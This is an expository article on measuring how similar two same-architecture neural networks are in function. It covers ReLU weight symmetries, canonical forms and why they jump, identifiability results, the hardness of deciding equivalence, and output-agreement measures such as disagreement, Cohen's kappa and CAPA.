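# Measuring how similar two neural networks of the same architecture are in function

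## How different weights can compute the same function

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through layers of simple units called neurons, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The network's *architecture* is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the connections between them and the operation each neuron performs, all of which stay fixed during training. Training adjusts the *weights*, a term that commonly covers both the weight of each connection and a further constant for each neuron, called its bias.

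A network's architecture and weights together determine its function, which is the output it gives for every possible input. Many different settings of the weights can produce the same function, and training can reach different ones depending on its seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) points out that networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights end up with weights that are far apart, yet compute similar functions.

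This makes it harder to tell how alike two networks are. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) lists some of the people who need to know: researchers checking whether they have reproduced a published model, engineers checking that a compressed network still behaves like the original, and owners who suspect that someone has copied their model and disguised the weights. They need a *similarity measure*, a rule that gives a pair of networks a number for how alike they are. A distance is the same kind of rule with the scale reversed, so that zero means no difference.

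A *metric* is a distance d that behaves like distance in ordinary space. It is symmetric, so d(A, B) = d(B, A). It is zero only when A and B are identical. It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C), so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. A *pseudometric* meets the same conditions, except that it can also be zero when A and B differ. This is often what one wants for neural networks, because two different lists of weights can compute the same function.

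### Two changes that leave a ReLU network's function alone

Most of the theory concerns networks of ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, it computes ReLU(w·x + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is active on an input x when w·x + b is positive.

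Take a network with one layer of such neurons between input and output, a "hidden" layer. Write wᵢ for the incoming weights of hidden neuron i, bᵢ for its bias and vᵢ for its outgoing weights, the ones that carry its result to the outputs. The whole network is then a sum with one term per hidden neuron, plus an output bias β:

$$f(x) = \beta + \sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

A *symmetry* is a change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged, and this formula has two obvious ones.

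The first is reordering the hidden neurons, which leaves the function unchanged because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Let the rows of a matrix W₁ be the hidden neurons' incoming weights and the columns of a matrix W₂ their outgoing weights. Reordering the neurons then means permuting the rows of W₁, the entries of the bias vector and the columns of W₂ in the same way. Permuting only the rows of W₁ changes the function, because each neuron's output is then multiplied by another neuron's outgoing weights.

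The second is scaling. Pick one neuron and a positive number c, multiply its incoming weights and bias by c, and divide its outgoing weights by c. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) whenever c is positive, the neuron's term becomes

$$\frac{v_i}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(c\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big) = \frac{v_i}{c}\,c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i) = v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

which is what it was before. A negative c would not do, because the neuron would then be active on the opposite half of the input space. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, write out the same argument for a neuron at any depth. In a deeper network both symmetries apply to every hidden layer separately, since the following layer can always absorb the change. The input and output layers have no such freedom.

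Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) calculate in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that a hidden layer of 128 neurons has 128! equivalent orderings, about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵. Each neuron's scaling factor c can also vary continuously without changing the outputs.

Reordering neurons works with any activation function (the operation a neuron applies to its total), provided the whole layer uses the same one. Scaling works only if multiplying the activation's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. This is true of leaky ReLU but not of ReLU6, which caps its output at 6. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over every part of an image, Deng and colleagues show that reordering and scaling apply to whole channels, not single positions (a channel is the output of one filter across the image). In a residual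 network, where a shortcut adds a block's input to its output, only the channels inside the block can be reordered and scaled independently. The channels on either side of the shortcut must be reordered and scaled in the same way.

### A worked example

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give a pair of networks small enough to check by hand. Each has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and no biases. The first has the weights

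$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the second has

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For an input (x₁, x₂), the hidden neurons of the first network compute ReLU(x₁) and 2·ReLU(x₂). The output layer multiplies these by 3 and 1, so the outputs are 3·ReLU(x₁) and 2·ReLU(x₂). The second network is the first with its hidden neurons swapped, so its hidden values are 2·ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁), in that order. Its first output is three times the second hidden value, and its second output is the first hidden value, so the outputs are again 3·ReLU(x₁) and 2·ReLU(x₂). The networks are *functionally equivalent* because they give the same outputs for every input. For example, both give (3, 2) for the input (1, 1) and (0, 8) for (−1, 4).

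Flattened into lists, the two networks' weights are (1, 0, 0, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0). The squared differences add up to 30, so the straight-line distance between the lists is √30, or about 5.5. A network whose weights are all zero, and which therefore outputs only zeros, is at a distance of √15 from the first network, or about 3.9. By this measure, the all-zero network is closer to the first network than the second is, even though the second computes exactly the same function as the first. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two lists, also misses the match. It is zero because the lists are perpendicular.

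Scaling can make the gap arbitrarily large. Multiplying the incoming weights of the first network's first neuron by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 moves the weights a distance of about 99 without changing the function. Straight-line distance is a valid metric on lists of weights, but it doesn't compare functions. A distance that did would be zero for all these pairs, which makes it a pseudometric on the weights.

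### Equivalence classes and canonical forms

Within one architecture, all weight settings that compute the same function form an *equivalence class*. The two networks above and the version with the 100-fold scaling belong to the same class, along with infinitely many others.

One way to deal with the redundancy is to bring both networks into *canonical form* before comparing their weights. The canonical form is the one setting that a fixed rule picks from each class of weight settings related by known symmetries.

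For ReLU networks, a common first step is to remove the scaling freedom by rescaling each hidden neuron's incoming weight vector to length one. Kutomanov's version works through the hidden layers in order, starting with the first. It divides each neuron's incoming weights and bias by ρ, the Euclidean length of the incoming weight vector, and multiplies the neuron's outgoing weights by ρ. The next layer's weights already include these factors when that layer is rescaled. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero is left unchanged because ρ is zero. The output layer is also left unchanged because no later layer can compensate, so rescaling it would change the network's outputs. Each rescaled neuron's incoming weights then form a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary where the neuron switches on, and the absolute value of its bias is the distance from that boundary to the origin of the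 layer's input space.

In the example, the first network's hidden neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 2), with lengths 1 and 2. The first neuron needs no change. The second becomes (0, 1), and its outgoing weight rises from 1 to 2. That gives

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The same steps turn the second network's incoming weights into (0, 1) and (1, 0), with the factor of 2 again moved into the output layer. The two networks now differ only in the order of their neurons. To fix the order, we sort the neurons by their first incoming weight, largest first, and break ties by the second weight in the same way. This swaps the second network's neurons and makes its matrices identical to those above, so the distance falls from 5.5 to zero. The version with the 100-fold scaling ends up with the same matrices.

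Sorting is the weak part of this method because a tiny change to two nearly tied neurons can reverse their order. Two networks with the same canonical form compute the same function, but networks with different canonical forms are guaranteed to compute different functions only if reordering and scaling are their only symmetries.

### When reordering and scaling are the only symmetries

*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) calls a setting of the weights *identifiable* if every other setting that computes the same function can be reached from it by reordering and scaling neurons. A setting is not identifiable if, for example, all the outgoing weights of a hidden neuron are zero, because its incoming weights can then take any values without changing the function.

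Rolnick and Körding use the geometry of a ReLU network's function to show when it determines the network's weights. The function is piecewise linear, with a boundary between linear regions of the input space wherever a neuron switches on or off. For a first-layer neuron, the boundary is a flat hyperplane whose equation gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a constant factor. For a neuron in a later layer, the boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron, and the amount of bending gives the weight between the two. They prove that if the boundaries of every two connected neurons cross somewhere, and the linear function changes at every boundary, then the function determines all the hidden layers' weights up to reordering and scaling, apart from a set of exceptional networks with zero volume. They also turned the proof into an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown network's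 weights from its outputs on chosen inputs. On small networks, some trained on images of handwritten digits, the algorithm recovered first-layer weights to high accuracy. In two-layer networks, it sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights.

Later work examined which architectures have identifiable settings. Phuong and Lampert had shown in 2020 that a region of identifiable settings exists when layers never get wider from input to output, but they compared each setting only with other generic ones, which exclude certain exceptional weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved a result for networks in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) covers nearly all architectures. It shows that whenever the input and all hidden layers have at least two neurons, some region of the weight space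 with non-zero volume consists of settings that are identifiable even when compared with all other settings.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives a sufficient condition under which two networks that agree on part of the input space must have the same weights, up to the two symmetries. They therefore agree on all other inputs too.

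Deng and colleagues studied rules that take any setting of the weights and return another with the same function. They showed that if such a rule is quasianalytic (a strong form of smoothness, in which the rule's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere), it must be a combination of reordering and positive scaling. Particular networks may still allow other weight changes that preserve their function, because the result covers only rules that apply to every setting of the weights.

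### When there are more

Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. In the simplest mechanism, which Rolnick and Körding describe, two neurons in consecutive layers are never active on the same input. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the first neuron outputs zero or the second outputs zero whatever it receives.

For example, suppose a network has a single input x and two first-layer neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). A second-layer neuron computes g = ReLU(w·h₁ + h₂ − 1), with w negative. When x is positive, h₂ is zero and the total is w·x − 1, which is below zero, so g = 0. When x is negative, h₁ is zero and g = ReLU(−x − 1), which does not depend on w. Setting w to −1 or −50 therefore gives the same function. Yet the unit-length rule turns the incoming weights (−1, 1) into roughly (−0.71, 0.71) and (−50, 1) into roughly (−1.00, 0.02),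 so the canonical forms differ. The two first-layer neurons are still never active together if every weight changes slightly, so networks like this fill a set of positive volume in the weight space.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick list this among four mechanisms. A neuron may never be active at all. A later layer may flatten out distinctions that earlier layers created, and so erase the effect of their weights. Or the values that reach a hidden layer may all lie in a flat subspace, in which case the next neuron's boundary can tilt around that subspace without any consequence. They then estimated how common such extra freedom is. Their yardstick was *functional dimension*, the number of independent ways in which small changes of the weights can change the function. Its maximum is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, since each neuron's scale is wasted, and a shortfall points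 to further symmetries. They drew 5,000 random settings for each of several small architectures:

| Width of input and hidden layers | Full dimension, three hidden layers | Full dimension, five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The method can only underestimate the dimension, so the true shares of networks with full dimension may be higher. The networks tested were also tiny and untrained. Greater width made full dimension more common only when the input grew along with the hidden layers. With the input size fixed at five, wider hidden layers made it slightly rarer. The existence theorems show that almost every architecture has a region of identifiable settings, but a randomly chosen deep network may well lie outside it.

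Full dimension rules out a continuous family of extra symmetries around a given setting, but a second, unrelated setting elsewhere could still compute the same function. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of functions whose weight settings fall into disconnected pieces, and of others whose settings cannot all be reached from one another by the symmetries. For networks with one hidden layer, Deng and colleagues show that almost every setting with full dimension is determined by its function, up to reordering and scaling. They leave the corresponding statement for deeper networks as an open question.

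In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts studies networks with a single hidden layer and the S-shaped tanh activation in place of ReLU. In these networks, weights can vary continuously without changing the function only if there are spare neurons. Scaling is not a symmetry, but flipping the sign of all of a neuron's weights and its bias is. A network is *reducible* if fewer neurons could compute the same function. With tanh, this happens exactly when a neuron has zero outgoing weight, has zero incoming weight, duplicates another neuron's incoming weight and bias, or duplicates them with the sign reversed. An irreducible network with h hidden neurons has an equivalence class of 2ʰ × h! isolated points, one for each combination of sign flips and orderings. A reducible network's equivalence class is instead a connected set.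 If two neurons are duplicates, for example, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weight can shift continuously from one to the other. When at least half the neurons are superfluous, any two members of the class can be joined by a path of at most seven straight segments along which the function stays constant.

Farrugia-Roberts also gives a canonical form that handles reducible networks. The procedure merges or zeroes out redundant neurons, flips signs so that incoming weights are positive, and then sorts the neurons. Two weight settings have the same canonical form exactly when they compute the same function, which the unit-length rule does not guarantee for deep ReLU networks. Reducible networks have zero volume in the tanh weight space, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that they still matter because training does not pick weights at random and may favour simple solutions.

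Deep ReLU networks can compute the same function with different weights even when they have no spare neurons. Grillo and Montúfar construct a region of weight settings where removing any neuron would change the function, but the weights can still vary continuously without changing it.

All of these results concern functions that are exactly equal. Functions that are only nearly equal can have very different weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues recount an earlier theorem that holds for networks of any depth with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. It gives a sequence of networks whose functions approach zero uniformly over the inputs, while any weights that compute those functions grow without limit, even though all-zero weights compute the zero function exactly.

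## Why a yes-or-no test of equivalence is not enough

Two networks trained separately are almost never exactly equivalent. For any function the architecture can compute, and any setting of the other weights, at most one value of the output bias β produces that function, because changing β shifts every output by the same amount. The set of all weights that compute the function, its equivalence class, therefore has zero volume in weight space, however many symmetries the network has.

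Most networks with one hidden layer have no symmetries other than reordering and scaling, a result recounted in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026). Their equivalence classes are therefore far smaller than this argument requires. For example, a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 101,770 weights and biases, but its equivalence class has only 128 dimensions, one for each hidden neuron's scale. A second training run would have to land exactly in that class to produce an equivalent network. Deeper networks can have extra symmetries, but the argument about the output bias still applies to them.

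This claim about trained networks is inferred, not a measured rate. An exact match is possible in principle, because training does not spread its results evenly over the weight space and computers store weights with a limited number of digits. But two runs with different seeds would have to agree to the last digit on every possible input. Even a copy of a network with rescaled neurons can fail a strict test, because rescaling preserves the function mathematically but rounding can change the last digits of the outputs.

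For practically any pair of networks that someone might want to compare, an equivalence test returns "different". It returns this for a network and a copy whose outputs are all 0.001 higher, and also for a digit classifier and a network that outputs only zeros. *Black Boxes, White Noise* (Farmahinifarahani and Lopes, 2023), a study of how to detect copied or similar models, calls functional equivalence "of limited interest". One of its examples is a pair of functions that give the same output on 9,000 of 10,000 inputs. In another, one function's output is always double the other's. The doubling example is more debatable. A classifier whose scores all double still chooses the same class, but a network that predicts doses of medicine would predict twice the dose.

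An obvious way to improve the test is to allow a tolerance and check whether the outputs of the two networks ever differ by ε or more. But this test already depends on a measure of degree, the largest difference between the outputs, and it shows only whether that difference reaches ε.

Allowing a tolerance does not make equivalence easier to decide either. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that exact equivalence of ReLU networks can be decided efficiently when they have one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. A "no" is therefore easy to check once someone has found a region of inputs where the networks differ, but every known method of confirming a "yes" can take impractically long in the worst case. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*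 (2021) proves that deciding equivalence within a tolerance is also coNP-complete.

### Canonical forms can jump

The distance between two networks' canonical forms is only a partial measure of how similar their functions are. Kutomanov writes that similar parameters in canonical form suggest similar functions, but networks with almost the same function can have canonical forms that are far apart.

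Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.500) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + 0.501)$$

Both incoming weights already have length one, so only the order of the neurons is left to choose. Suppose the rule is to sort them by bias, smallest first. The incoming weights are then (1, −1) and the biases (0.500, 0.501).

If the first bias rises from 0.500 to 0.502, the output rises by 0.002 where x is at least −0.500, by less than that between −0.502 and −0.500, and not at all below −0.502. But 0.502 is larger than 0.501, so the neurons change places and the sorted incoming weights become (−1, 1). Each entry has changed by 2, so the distance is √(2² + 2²) = √8, or about 2.83.

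With a single input, a weight of length one can only be 1 or −1, so the incoming weights of two such networks can be at most 2.83 apart. The network ReLU(x + 0.500) + ReLU(x + 0.501) counts as closer to the original, at a distance of 2, even though its output grows twice as fast for large x.

If the two biases had been closer together, an even smaller change would have caused the same jump. Near ties are hard to avoid in wide layers. If a layer has 2,048 neurons whose biases all lie in a range of length 1, consecutive biases in the sorted order differ by at most about 0.0005 on average. Kutomanov notes that one training step can reverse the order of two such neurons, and that sorting by how often or how strongly each neuron is active has the same problem.

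Sorting on the incoming weight instead would fix this example, because small changes to weights of 1 and −1 cannot reverse their order. But the same problem would then arise in other networks.

### Why no sorting rule escapes this

A sorted list of numbers changes smoothly as the numbers change, because two numbers are equal at the moment they swap places. A neuron has several parameters, though, so two neurons can swap places in a sorted list while they still differ, and the list then jumps.

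*Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) gives an argument about points in a plane that also applies to neurons. Take two hidden neurons, A and B, that both have an incoming weight of 1. Plot each as a point whose coordinates are its bias and its outgoing weight. Start with A at (0.6, 1) and B at (0.4, 1), and rotate the pair by half a turn around their midpoint. The biases and outgoing weights change gradually, and so does the network's function. At the end, A and B have swapped places. The network now differs from the original only in the order of its neurons, so its canonical form must be the same.

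Suppose the canonical form lists the neuron at (0.6, 1) first. That neuron is A at the start and B at the end, so somewhere along the way the rule must switch from listing A first to listing B first. The neurons are 0.2 apart throughout, so at that moment the canonical form jumps by 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28. This argument applies to every way of choosing an order because it does not depend on the details of the rule.

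Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that no continuous canonical form exists for two or more items with two or more coordinates each, if the items can come in any order. They write about points in space, but the neurons of a hidden layer are the same kind of mathematical object. The result holds even if we require continuity only where all the items differ, so identical neurons are not the cause.

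Many different jumps can also be possible from the same point. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that sorts items by their first coordinate and uses the others to break ties. If n different items all tie on the first coordinate, arbitrarily small changes can put them in any of the n! possible orders.

### Taking the minimum over all orders

It is possible to remove the effect of the order without choosing a standard one. Rescale both networks, compare them under every reordering of one network's hidden neurons, and keep the smallest distance:

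$$d(A, B) = \min_{\pi} \lVert \pi(A) - B \rVert$$

Here A and B are the two lists of rescaled weights, and π runs over all reorderings. Sverdlov and colleagues show that a minimum of this kind is a metric if we treat lists that differ only in order as the same.

The distance d(A, B) also changes continuously. If A moves by δ, d(A, B) changes by at most δ. The reordering that gave the smallest distance before the move is still available afterwards, and under it the distance grows by at most δ. Applying the same argument to the reverse move shows that the distance cannot shrink by more than δ. In the example with the two biases, the best reordering pairs each neuron with its own earlier version, so the distance is 0.002 instead of 2.83.

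Sverdlov and colleagues also prove that wherever a continuous canonical form is impossible, no canonical form can reproduce these minimum distances. In those cases, the neurons have to be ordered to suit each pair of networks, because standardising each network separately and then subtracting does not always give the minimum distance.

Even then, a distance between weights can be a poor guide to the distance between functions. Close weights do give close functions on any bounded set of inputs, but functions near zero can need very large weights, as Bona-Pellissier and colleagues recount. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) shows that this happens with every activation function that is not constant and has no infinitely steep parts. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give a ReLU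 example with two inputs and two hidden neurons. One member of their family is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1 - 0.01x_2).$$

When both inputs are between −1 and 1, the two terms nearly cancel and the output is at most 0.1 in size, so the function is close to that of the all-zero network. But its slope changes abruptly by 100 along the line x₁ = 0. A hidden neuron can produce that change only if its incoming weight times its outgoing weight is 100 in size, so at least one of the two must be at least 10 in size. No reordering or rescaling can therefore bring all the weights close to zero. If we replace 10 with 100 and 0.01 with 0.0001, the output shrinks to at most 0.01 in size, while some weight must be at least 100.

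Berner and colleagues find conditions under which close functions have close weights. For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, they restrict the weights to exclude awkward cases and compare the slopes of the functions as well as the outputs. Then, for a suitable choice of equivalent weights, no weight differs by more than four times the square root of the largest difference between the slopes.

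Results about hidden activations that hold for models with exactly equal functions can also fail badly for models with nearly equal ones. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family of models that includes many classifiers and language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, then under a mild condition their final hidden activations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. But Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs whose probabilities are as close as one likes, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and whose activations are still far from matching in this way. They also found substantial mismatches between the activations of image classifiers that performed about equally well.

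### What ranking, tracking and thresholds require

Kutomanov gives three reasons for measuring the degree of similarity: to rank models by how close they are to a reference or to each other, to track continuous changes in a model, and to set thresholds for decisions. The paper gives no evidence for these needs and still has placeholders where citations for tracking and thresholds should go. The needs are still useful to consider because each requires something different from a measure.

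Ranking requires only the correct order, which stays the same if every distance is squared. The difficulty is in deciding which order is correct. Suppose one copy of a network is off by 0.002 on every input, while another is exact except on one input in a million, where it is off by 1. The second copy is closer on average, with a mean difference of 0.000001 against 0.002, but the first is much closer if we compare the largest differences. The average is probably the better guide for an app that sorts holiday photos, while the maximum would be more of a concern for software that controls a car's brakes.

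**Tracking** requires a continuous measure, one that changes slightly when the function changes slightly. A distance between sorted canonical forms could jump at a training step where two biases cross, even if little else changes. The measure should also not change when the weights move along a symmetry, since Kutomanov wants to separate real changes in function from moves between equivalent settings. Some useful measures are only approximately continuous. For example, the share of images that two classifiers label differently changes in steps of one image, but with 10,000 images each step is only 0.01 percentage points.

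**Thresholds** require a calibrated scale, which is the most demanding of the three requirements because the size of each score matters, not just its rank. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes define two functions as similar if the correlation between their outputs exceeds a threshold θ. A single value of θ works across different tasks and network sizes only if it represents roughly the same degree of similarity in each. Squaring distances preserves their ranking but turns 0.1 into 0.01, which can move a pair across a fixed threshold. One way to calibrate the scale is to measure pairs whose relationship is already known, such as slightly modified copies and networks trained independently on the same data.

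A threshold also differs from equivalence when there are more than two networks. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. But if A and B are 0.1 apart, and so are B and C, the triangle inequality guarantees only that A and C are at most 0.2 apart. A copy of a copy can therefore be more than 0.1 from the original, even though each copy is within 0.1 of the network it was made from.

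### Properties to ask of a measure

The metric axioms are a reasonable place to start. Without symmetry, the distance from the original to the copy can differ from the distance from the copy to the original, as happens with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The triangle inequality limits how much error can build up along a chain of copies. The condition on zero has to be looser than a metric's. The distance should be zero exactly when two networks compute the same function, even if their weights differ, which makes it a pseudometric. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar adjustment for hidden activations, where researchers require the distance to be zero exactly when a chosen kind of transformation, such as a reordering or a rotation, turns one network's activations into the other's.

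A similarity measure must be invariant to a network's symmetries, but not to changes that alter its function. The order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, but each output of a classifier stands for a specific class. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure that allows any reordering, if applied to outputs, will count two classifiers as equivalent even when each is completely certain of a different class.

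Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose three criteria:

- *Dataset independence.* The result should depend on the networks and not on a sample of inputs. One reason is the risk of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only particular inputs trigger.
- *Symmetry invariance.* Transformations that leave the function unchanged should leave the result unchanged.
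- *Tractable scaling.* The measure should be efficient to compute even for the largest networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues count random sampling as too slow, because halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

Common methods fail at least one of these criteria. The result of comparing outputs on a sample depends on the sample. The result of comparing raw weights can change when hidden neurons are reordered. An exact check over all inputs meets the first two criteria but is coNP-complete.

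Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that today's networks "do not appear to admit" a measure that meets all three criteria, and they build one for a different class of networks, which compute polynomials. They do not prove their conjecture about today's networks. It cannot be proved from the criteria as stated, because a useless measure that gives every pair of networks the value 1 meets all three. The criteria would also have to require that the measure tell different functions apart.

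With that addition, the complexity results lend the conjecture some support. Suppose an efficient algorithm could compute, for any two ReLU networks with two hidden layers, a distance that is zero only when their functions are equal. Checking whether the distance is zero would then decide equivalence. Deciding equivalence for these networks is coNP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

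This hardness result doesn't rule out useful measures. It concerns the worst case, and its proof relies on networks built to encode logical formulas, which may be very different from trained ones. For one class of networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that decides equivalence for all but exceptional weights. An approximate measure might also be good enough for most purposes.

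### The case for depending on data

Dataset independence is the most questionable of the three criteria. Equivalence needs no data because it requires the functions to agree on every input. Measuring how much two functions differ, however, requires deciding how much each input counts. Using the largest difference does not avoid this choice. ReLU(x) and 1.001·ReLU(x) differ by 0.001x for positive x, so their largest difference is infinite unless we restrict the range of x. Choosing that range again means deciding which inputs matter. The measure that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose needs no dataset, but it corresponds to an average over inputs from a Gaussian distribution, so it still depends on an assumption about the inputs.

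Comparing networks on data from the actual task also gives more weight to the inputs that matter to users. Kutomanov argues for comparing neurons on a representative sample because it shows how they behave in the most important parts of the input space. Nearly every possible 28 × 28 image looks like static on a television. If two classifiers agree on all handwritten digits and disagree only on static, someone who wants to read postcodes can use either.

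An experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues shows how a score that ignores the data can misjudge functional similarity. They trained very small networks to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different distributions of inputs, and compared their data-free score with the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions but only 0.61 for the ninth. In that distribution, the fourth number was always −10, so it was almost never the right answer and the networks learned never to choose it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that a substantial part of the weights no longer influenced the answer but still counted towards the score.

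Because the measure uses data, it gives two functions a distance of zero if they agree on every input it counts, even if they differ on others. Missing those differences is acceptable when choosing between two digit readers, but not when looking for a backdoor, because whoever planted it will have made sure that the network behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

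## Comparing outputs on a sample of inputs

The simplest way to measure how much two networks differ in function is to run both on a chosen set of inputs, called the *probe set*, and compare their outputs on each input. The results are then combined into one number, usually an average.

Comparing outputs avoids most of the problems with comparing weights, since reordering or rescaling hidden neurons can't change the score. It also works for networks with different architectures, and most of the measures only require running the networks. Klabunde and colleagues note that the outputs of classifiers don't have to be aligned, because their order is fixed.

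### Measures that use only the predicted class

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, are run on a probe set of N inputs. On input i, A predicts aᵢ and B predicts bᵢ. Their error rates, e and e′, are the fractions of the probe set that A and B respectively get wrong.

The crudest measure is the accuracy difference, |e − e′|, where e and e′ are the two networks' error rates. It is popular because it needs only one number per network. But two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of the inputs have an accuracy difference of zero, even if they never make a mistake on the same input.

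*Disagreement* is the share of the probe set on which the two predictions differ:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_i]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the predictions differ and 0 when they match. For the two classifiers that never share a mistake, D is 20%. Unlike the accuracy difference, disagreement can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

If classifiers A and B have error rates e and e′, the fraction D of inputs on which they disagree is at most e + e′, because they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. D is also at least |e − e′|, because on at least that fraction of inputs the less accurate classifier is wrong and the other is right. Two very accurate classifiers therefore cannot disagree on many inputs, even if they work very differently inside.

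Several measures try to correct for this. Klabunde and colleagues describe one by Fort and colleagues that divides D by the error rate of one of the networks, which makes the result depend on which network one picks. *Min-max-normalised disagreement* treats both networks alike. It gives the position of D between its lowest and highest possible values:

$$D_{\text{norm}} = \frac{D - |e - e'|}{\min(e + e',\,1) - |e - e'|}$$

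*Cohen's kappa*, which comes from research on agreement between human raters, corrects for chance instead of accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_o = 1 - D, \qquad p_e = \sum_c \frac{k_c}{N}\cdot\frac{k'_c}{N}$$

Here k_c and k′_c are the numbers of times A and B predict class c. The expected agreement pₑ is how often A and B would match, on average, if we randomly shuffled each network's predictions across the inputs. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

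### One pair, several scores

Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 10% and 12% on 1,000 inputs from ten equally common classes, and they disagree on 14% of the inputs.

With these error rates, D could be anything from 2% to 22%. The normalised disagreement is (0.14 − 0.02) / (0.22 − 0.02) = 0.60, so the pair is more than halfway from the least possible disagreement to the greatest. If each network predicts every class about 100 times, pₑ is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10 and kappa is (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.84, which looks like a close match.

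Both calculations are correct, but their baselines differ. Kappa's baseline is random guessing, and any two decent classifiers agree far more often than that. A more informative baseline is a pair of networks with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes. Both networks would be right on 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2% of the inputs. Both would be wrong on 1.2%, and if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would match on a ninth of those. They would therefore agree on 79.3% of the inputs and disagree on 20.7%. The actual pair disagrees on 14%, so its mistakes overlap more than unrelated ones would, but far from completely.

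Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build a measure on this baseline, which they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p\,\bar p' + \frac{(1 - \bar p)(1 - \bar p')}{C - 1}$$

If we use only the predicted classes, c_obs is the share of inputs on which the networks agree, p̄ and p̄′ are their accuracies, and C is the number of classes. For the example, CAPA is (0.860 − 0.793) / (1 − 0.793), or about 0.32, compared with a kappa of 0.84. A CAPA of 0.32 means the networks' agreement is about a third of the way from the level expected if their mistakes were unrelated to perfect agreement.

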